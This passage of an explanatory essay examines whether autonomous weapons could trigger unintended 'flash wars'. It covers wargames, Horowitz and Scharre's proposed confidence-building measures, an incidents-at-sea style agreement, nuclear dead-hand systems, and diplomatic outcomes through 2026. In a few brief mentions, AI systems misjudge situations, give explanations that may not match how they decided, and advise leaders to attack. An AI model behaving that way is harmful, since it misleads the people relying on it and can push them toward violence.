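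The argument still holds on reliability and testing. AI agents can still misread what people want or misjudge their surroundings, and a weapon in a crisis may have no chance to correct its mistake. Engineers can test a self-driving car on real roads, but, as Scharre pointed out, nobody has a collection of real surprise attacks on which to train or test a model. The model's explanation of a decision also might not reflect how it reached that decision.

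A weapon with rigid rules may apply them where they do not fit, but its owner knows what the rules are. A weapon that interprets broad guidance may behave better on average, but both its owner and its rival would find it harder to predict. When a missile is four seconds away, a navy would probably still rely on simpler software because it can react faster than a large model.

### Would leaders let it happen?

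When the shooting at the reef stops, two governments have lost some boats, but nobody has died. Horowitz and Scharre concede that in most cases people would still decide how to respond to such an incident. A flash war would follow only if the automated exchanges continued until leaders could not ignore the result, or if leaders misread the incident and chose to retaliate. Machine speed matters less in the second case, which depends on misperception and political pressure, and these made crises dangerous long before autonomous weapons existed.

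Leys thinks autonomy might even make retaliation less likely. In one of his five scenarios, a Russian air defence battery shoots down a Turkish jet, and Russia suggests that its autonomous targeting system malfunctioned. Turkey demands American military action. The United States cannot check Russia's explanation, but can use it as a reason to hold back: "If there is no one to blame, there is no one to bomb." Leys accepts that leaders might retaliate anyway to protect their credibility.

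In another scenario, an American combat drone rams a Chinese one that has flown too close to a crewed fighter. The public would probably be less angry than if a pilot had died. Leys compares the outcry when Iran detained ten US sailors in January 2016 with the muted reaction when China seized a US Navy underwater drone that December. But leaders who expect a mild reaction may send out more patrols, so he concludes that autonomous weapons may make this kind of crisis "more likely but less dangerous". The reef example fits that description as long as the patrols remain uncrewed, but it would no longer fit if the missile hit a coastguard ship.

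Leaders might also keep such weapons at home when tension rises. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* outlines a talk in which he examined autonomous weapons' potential for greater speed and less human control. Speed gives leaders a reason to deploy the weapons, but the loss of control gives them a reason to hold back, especially in a crisis, when they most want to choose what happens next. In his 2026 article, which is mainly about nuclear weapons, Horowitz leans towards expecting restraint. He notes that many alarming predictions assume leaders will limit their own choices, which they usually try hard to avoid, and that militaries want systems that work.

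He does not expect restraint everywhere. A state that is confident its nuclear forces could survive an attack and strike back has little reason to risk automating them. One that doubts this, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, might be more tempted. Fast conventional fighting could add to the temptation. A government that fears losing before it has time to think might plan to launch its nuclear weapons on the first warning of an attack, or let local commanders launch them without further orders. By speeding up conventional fighting, autonomous weapons could widen a war even if they do not control any nuclear weapons.

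Altmann and Sauer are more pessimistic, partly because they also consider deliberate attacks. Swarms would be cheap, would put no soldiers at risk and would be hard to defend against, which would give both sides a strong incentive to strike first. The result could be a war that neither side had wanted, although it would not be a flash war, since somebody would have chosen to attack. Altmann and Sauer assume that swarms will generally beat defences, but admit that it is unclear how countermeasures will develop. They also limit their claim about runaway escalation to rivals that both have autonomous weapons, since the loop would not form against an opponent without them.

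### Evidence from cases, wargames and experiments

No war has yet started because two states' autonomous weapons fought each other, so the evidence is indirect. Scharre's 2020 doctoral thesis drew on more than 50 case studies. Case studies can show that each step in the argument has happened somewhere, but not how often all the steps would occur together.

A wargame comes closer to testing the whole sequence. For *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, ran one in which players commanded AI and autonomous systems in a conventional conflict. The speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. The players also switched their systems between levels of autonomy to signal resolve. This weakens the hope that leaders will hold such weapons back, because a government may give up some control to frighten its opponent.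 The RAND team expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate.

The RAND team also found that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment, although crewed systems may still deter better. The first finding casts doubt on Leys's argument that the United States' promise to defend South Korea would become less believable if it replaced its troops there with robots, since robots cannot "die heroically".

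The RAND result shows that the mechanism is plausible, but one game is not enough to estimate how likely it is. RAND called the study exploratory and recommended more games. The outcome also partly reflects people's choices about how the imaginary weapons behave. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* proposes a more scientific approach, using wargames with controlled variables and enough repetitions for statistical tests. For this question, that would mean playing the same crisis many times with the weapons' autonomy switched on in half the games, and counting how often each version ended in war.

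CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two concerns in the literature: defence planners could rely on brittle, opaque AI recommendations, and fast weapons could inadvertently escalate a conflict at the tactical level. Experiments in which a language model advises leaders to attack bear on the first concern. A president can still reject the advice, and may have hours to do so. These experiments do not show what two armed vessels would do at a range of 1 kilometre.

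Experiments on people matter to both concerns because they indicate how useful the remaining human check would be. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people with a little knowledge and experience of AI tend to be overconfident in it and are more likely to defer to a machine when they should not. Greater experience reduces the problem. Horowitz also warns that officers may make the opposite error, distrusting a system that has become reliable and ignoring it when it correctly identifies a false alarm.

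## What did Horowitz and Scharre propose, and what have governments done?

A person supervising a weapon may be too slow or too trusting to stop a clash, so governments could try to make clashes rarer by agreeing beforehand how their machines will behave. Horowitz and Scharre explored this idea in the second half of their January 2021 CNAS report, drawing on workshops held in Washington, Oxford, Stanford and online in 2019 and 2020. The report came out of a CNAS project on AI and international stability that came after the Ethical Autonomy Project and was funded by the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a philanthropic foundation.

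By then they had widened their subject from weapons to military AI in general. They compared AI to the internal combustion engine because armed forces will use it for recruitment and surveillance as well as for fighting. Some of the dangers they discussed could arise without autonomous weapons. For example, software that gives early warning of an attack could mislead a president. A military that fears falling behind could also skip tests to field a system before its rivals, which would push them to skip tests too.

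### Why confidence-building measures?

Arms control agreements require states to give up a weapon or some use of it. Horowitz and Scharre thought such agreements were worth studying for military AI, but left them outside the report's scope. They noted that the more useful a weapon seems for winning wars, the harder it is to regulate. Confidence-building measures, such as notifications, hotlines and rules of behaviour, require less of states. Two governments can adopt them while remaining enemies and keeping their weapons, as long as both want to avoid a war neither intends.

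The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline on that basis in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Such measures have had mixed results since. India and China agreed in 1996 and 2005 to limit military activity along their disputed border, but their troops killed one another there in 2020. They fought mostly without firearms, and Horowitz and Scharre think the agreements probably kept the death toll down.

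They offered 13 measures as "preliminary concepts" for study, and did not advocate any of them. The measures fall into four groups:

- **Broad:** promoting norms, dialogues between academics, dialogues between militaries, and a code of conduct.
- **Technical:** public commitments to testing, openness about test procedures, international testing standards, and shared civilian research on AI safety.
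- **Behavioural:** an agreement on incidents, markings that show how autonomous a system is, and areas where autonomous systems may not go.
- **Nuclear:** human control over launch decisions, and no nuclear weapons on uncrewed aircraft or vessels designed to return to base.

Most of the broad measures carry little risk because they commit countries to little. Talks between militaries look the most useful. Before one navy sends autonomous boats into contested waters, officers from another could ask in private what the boats will do if a ship comes close. A code of conduct is riskier because a country that trusted it and held back its own programme would be vulnerable if a rival cheated. Horowitz and Scharre expected democracies to be more likely to comply.

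The technical measures could backfire, because if the United States helps a rival test its military AI better, the rival's weapons will have fewer accidents but also fight better. Horowitz and Scharre did not decide whether accidents or more effective rival weapons are the greater danger. The answer probably depends on where the weapons are and whether the countries are at war. When armed drones from two countries patrol the same strait in peacetime, each country benefits if the other's drones are reliable, but once a war has begun, each would prefer the other's drones to fail. One compromise is to publish test procedures without the technical details, much as the US military already promotes legal reviews of weapons without releasing the reviews.

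### An incidents agreement for machines

Horowitz and Scharre's most developed proposal is an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972. Their warships had been harassing each other at close quarters. The agreement regulated dangerous manoeuvres, gave the two navies ways to signal what they were doing, and set up regular meetings to discuss problems. According to CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), by the retired US Navy submariner Tom Shugart, collisions and near-collisions afterwards became fewer and less severe, though Soviet ships still "shouldered" American ones in the 1980s.

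The new agreement would cover autonomous systems at sea and in the air. States could tell each other about deployments in disputed areas, consult about incidents and perhaps open a hotline for use during them. Horowitz and Scharre also drew on prize law, the old European rules for warships and privateers. Like a drone that has lost its radio link, a captain months from home could not ask for orders, so the rules set out in advance which ships he could attack and how he had to treat their crews.

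Arms control is hard to verify because outsiders cannot see a weapon's software settings. Rules about behaviour avoid this problem. If a rule requires drones to stay at least 500 metres from crewed ships, the other side's radar can record a breach, whether software or a remote pilot caused it.

One rule Horowitz and Scharre considered is a "shoot-second posture", under which autonomous systems fire only if someone has fired at them. A country could announce on its own that anyone who shoots at its autonomous ship should expect it to shoot back. If every country did the same, none of their machines would shoot first. They compared this to telling other drivers that you will keep to the right and suggesting that they do so too. In the earlier example of two countries' vessels at a reef, A's vessel would not have fired warning shots at a boat just for coming close, so B's vessel would have had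 no reason to launch its missile.

The rule works only if the machine can correctly detect when it is under attack. A swarm whose software mistook a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame would open fire as if in self-defence. Two countries might also disagree about whether a warning shot counts as an attack. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledged in a note that letting software decide on self-defence creates new risks in a crisis.

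Compliance would also be difficult to check. According to Shugart, rivals cannot readily verify how a drone is programmed to respond to an attack or a close approach. They would not learn that a drone breaks the shoot-second rule until it fired first. Observability is therefore a much greater advantage for rules about distance and speed.

Even a clear rule may not last if militaries can gain an advantage by breaking it. Submarines in the First World War had to surface to follow prize law, which exposed them to attack, and the result was unrestricted submarine warfare. Shugart sees a similar temptation in naval missile combat today, where firing first is an advantage. A shoot-second rule is therefore most likely to hold on routine patrols and least likely when a fleet expects an attack within the hour.

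Relations between the United States and China give mixed evidence about the chances of such a deal. The two countries signed agreements on military encounters in 1998 and 2014, but dangerous incidents continued. In February 2020, however, Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, publicly called for confidence-building measures that would include military AI, and cited the 1972 agreement as a model.

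Markings and off-limits areas both raise problems. A light meant to signal autonomy would not prove that a boat is autonomous, since a navy could switch it on aboard a remotely piloted boat to frighten others away. A fighter pilot who tips a wing to show the missiles underneath sends a more believable signal because others can see the missiles. Even a light used honestly could mislead if the system changes modes or foreign crews misunderstand it. Off-limits areas would be most useful in contested waters, but a government may fear that keeping its drones out of those waters will weaken its claim to them.

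### Why would a state automate its nuclear forces?

A promise to keep humans in control of launch decisions would rule out a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if a first strike kills a country's leaders. Horowitz and Scharre thought a state would lose little if another cheated, since most would sign only if they already meant to keep humans in control. For the same reason, the promise might not change the plans of the states most tempted to automate.

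*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) traced that temptation to a state's doubts that it could strike back after a nuclear attack. Its main example is Perimeter, a Soviet system that former officers described after the Cold War. Accounts differ on how automatic it was and whether it ever entered service. In most accounts, officers would switch it on during a crisis. If its sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory, it would check for contact with the General Staff. If no order to halt came within a set period of about 15 minutes to an hour, launch authority would pass to duty officers in a bunker, who could launch rockets to broadcast launch codes to the missile silos. A person would still make the final decision, but it might be a fairly junior officer whose superiors were dead or out of reach.

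The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, which seems odd for a deterrent. According to the former officers, its purpose was to calm the Soviet leaders. Without it, a leader who saw an unclear warning might launch at once for fear of losing the chance, whereas one who trusted Perimeter could wait to see whether the warning was false. Horowitz and Scharre accepted that banning dead hands might therefore make some false alarms more dangerous.

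This is a real benefit, but it depends on the system working correctly in conditions that nobody can fully test. Automation also removes steps at which somebody might have stopped a mistaken launch. Publicly threatening automatic retaliation is harder still, because a government cannot easily prove what its software will do. Horowitz and colleagues compared it to a game of chicken in which a driver tears out the steering wheel but cannot throw it out of the window, so the opponent does not know that the driver has given up control.

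Automation has also drawn interest in states with strong arsenals. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* predicts that the United States would prefer its existing systems, but *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) quotes two American writers, Lowther and McGiffin, who argued in 2019 that the country might need an automated response system based on AI. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, rejected the idea that year and called launching nuclear weapons "the ultimate human decision".

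Human control over the launch also does not extend to the computers that inform the decision. In the late Cold War, the KGB ran a computer program called VRYAN to tell Soviet leaders when they would need to strike first to keep the United States from gaining decisive superiority. People remained in charge throughout, but intelligence officers tended to feed the program reports that matched what the leaders already believed, so its results gave the leaders a distorted picture and reinforced their fears. Those fears peaked in 1983, when Moscow reportedly raised the readiness of some forces during a NATO exercise called Able Archer.

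The other nuclear measure would ban putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed submarines, bombers or other craft that can return to base. Missiles would be exempt. In 2021, Horowitz and Scharre knew of no state that had deployed such a craft, and thought states would find it easier to give up something they did not yet have. Russia was a possible obstacle because it was developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that the ban might cover, depending on its design.

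### Shugart's version for the Pacific

Shugart turned the general proposals into draft rules for American and Chinese uncrewed systems. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS for research on confidence-building measures for autonomous weapons, which probably supported his report. At a workshop the grant funded, one participant thought people had spent more hours on the subject that day than in all the time before. That was surely a guess, but it suggests that people had done little work on the subject since 2021.

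In *Uncrewed but Confident*, Shugart (2024) found gaps in existing agreements. The 2014 US-China memorandum appears to exclude uncrewed warships. It has a rule against shining lasers at the other side's personnel, but none against blinding a drone's sensors or jamming its control link. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel near an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea and then hit it. The Russian pilot's conduct would have broken the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea if the American aircraft had had a crew. But Shugart doubts that a better rule would have prevented the collision, because such rules can't stop a state that wants to interfere.

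He would base new rules on what each side can observe, including a drone's position, speed, markings, broadcasts and, in some cases, weapons. It is hard to verify whether software or a remote operator is in control, so his rules would cover both remotely piloted and autonomous craft. Negotiators would also avoid arguing over what "autonomous" means, which has occupied the UN talks for years.

Shugart recommends three steps. First, the United States, preferably with allies, would declare that it will apply the existing rules to its own uncrewed craft. Second, it would negotiate small amendments with China. Third, a fuller agreement would set radio frequencies for contact with uncrewed craft, protect their sensors, ban nuclear weapons on them and provide a signal for a craft that has "gone rogue". Either side could suspend everything except the nuclear ban at any time.

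That escape clause would make the agreement easier to sign, but either government could use it just when the rules were most needed. Shugart expects this. His scenario exercises indicated that the measures might not work in a full crisis, when both sides might want to attack each other's drones to show resolve without killing anyone, a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder. He thinks the measures would help mainly in ordinary times, by preventing accidents that could lead to crises. China may also be reluctant. In his account, Beijing treats military communication links as a reward for good American behaviour and wants trust before verification, while Western governments hope that verification will create trust.

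CNAS has since moved further from autonomous weapons. *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability* describes CNAS's current project, which the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving supports. Safe military AI is one of the project's five lines of work. The others are dangerous capabilities and loss of control in advanced AI, the governance of computing hardware, Chinese decision-making, and economic policy.

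### What governments have agreed

In February 2023 the United States launched a non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 states had endorsed it by late 2024, but not China or Russia. Endorsing states commit to test military AI throughout its life, put senior officials in charge of high-consequence uses, and keep the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. These commitments are close to the code of conduct and testing commitments in the 2021 report, but the declaration sets no rules for what should happen when two countries' drones meet.

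Horowitz was at the Pentagon by then and had just led the revision of Directive 3000.09, so some influence is plausible. But the resemblance is weak evidence for it, because the declaration's wording follows the Pentagon's AI principles, which date from early 2020 and which the CNAS report reprints. According to a CNAS commentary, the declaration "could easily die on the vine" without significant American effort.

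The nuclear proposals have come closest to agreement between rivals. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This closely matches the first nuclear measure, but it is a statement by two leaders with no means of verification, and it covers only the decision itself. The first version of the Political Declaration went further and called for human involvement in actions critical to informing or carrying out a nuclear decision. That would have covered a program like VRYAN, but the version issued in November 2023 left the passage out.

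Support from the major powers has weakened at the REAIM international summits on military AI. The United States and China both backed the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed the closing document and China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China did not.

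The UN talks on legal limits for autonomous weapons reached a decision in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Nearly 100 countries had backed negotiations on binding rules, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026), but the conference works by consensus, so any state can block a text. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that by 3:30 in the morning "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

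States will now spend up to two years drafting an "instrument", but they have not yet decided what legal force it will have. In *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, Farge (2026) attributes the weak outcome to Russian opposition, while Løvold, who favours binding rules, also blames the United States.

The result supports Horowitz and Scharre's point that states resist limits on weapons they expect to need, but it does not show that states will accept milder measures instead. The United States and China could reach an incidents agreement outside the UN by amending their 2014 memorandum, but as of early December 2026 there is no public sign that they have extended it to uncrewed craft.
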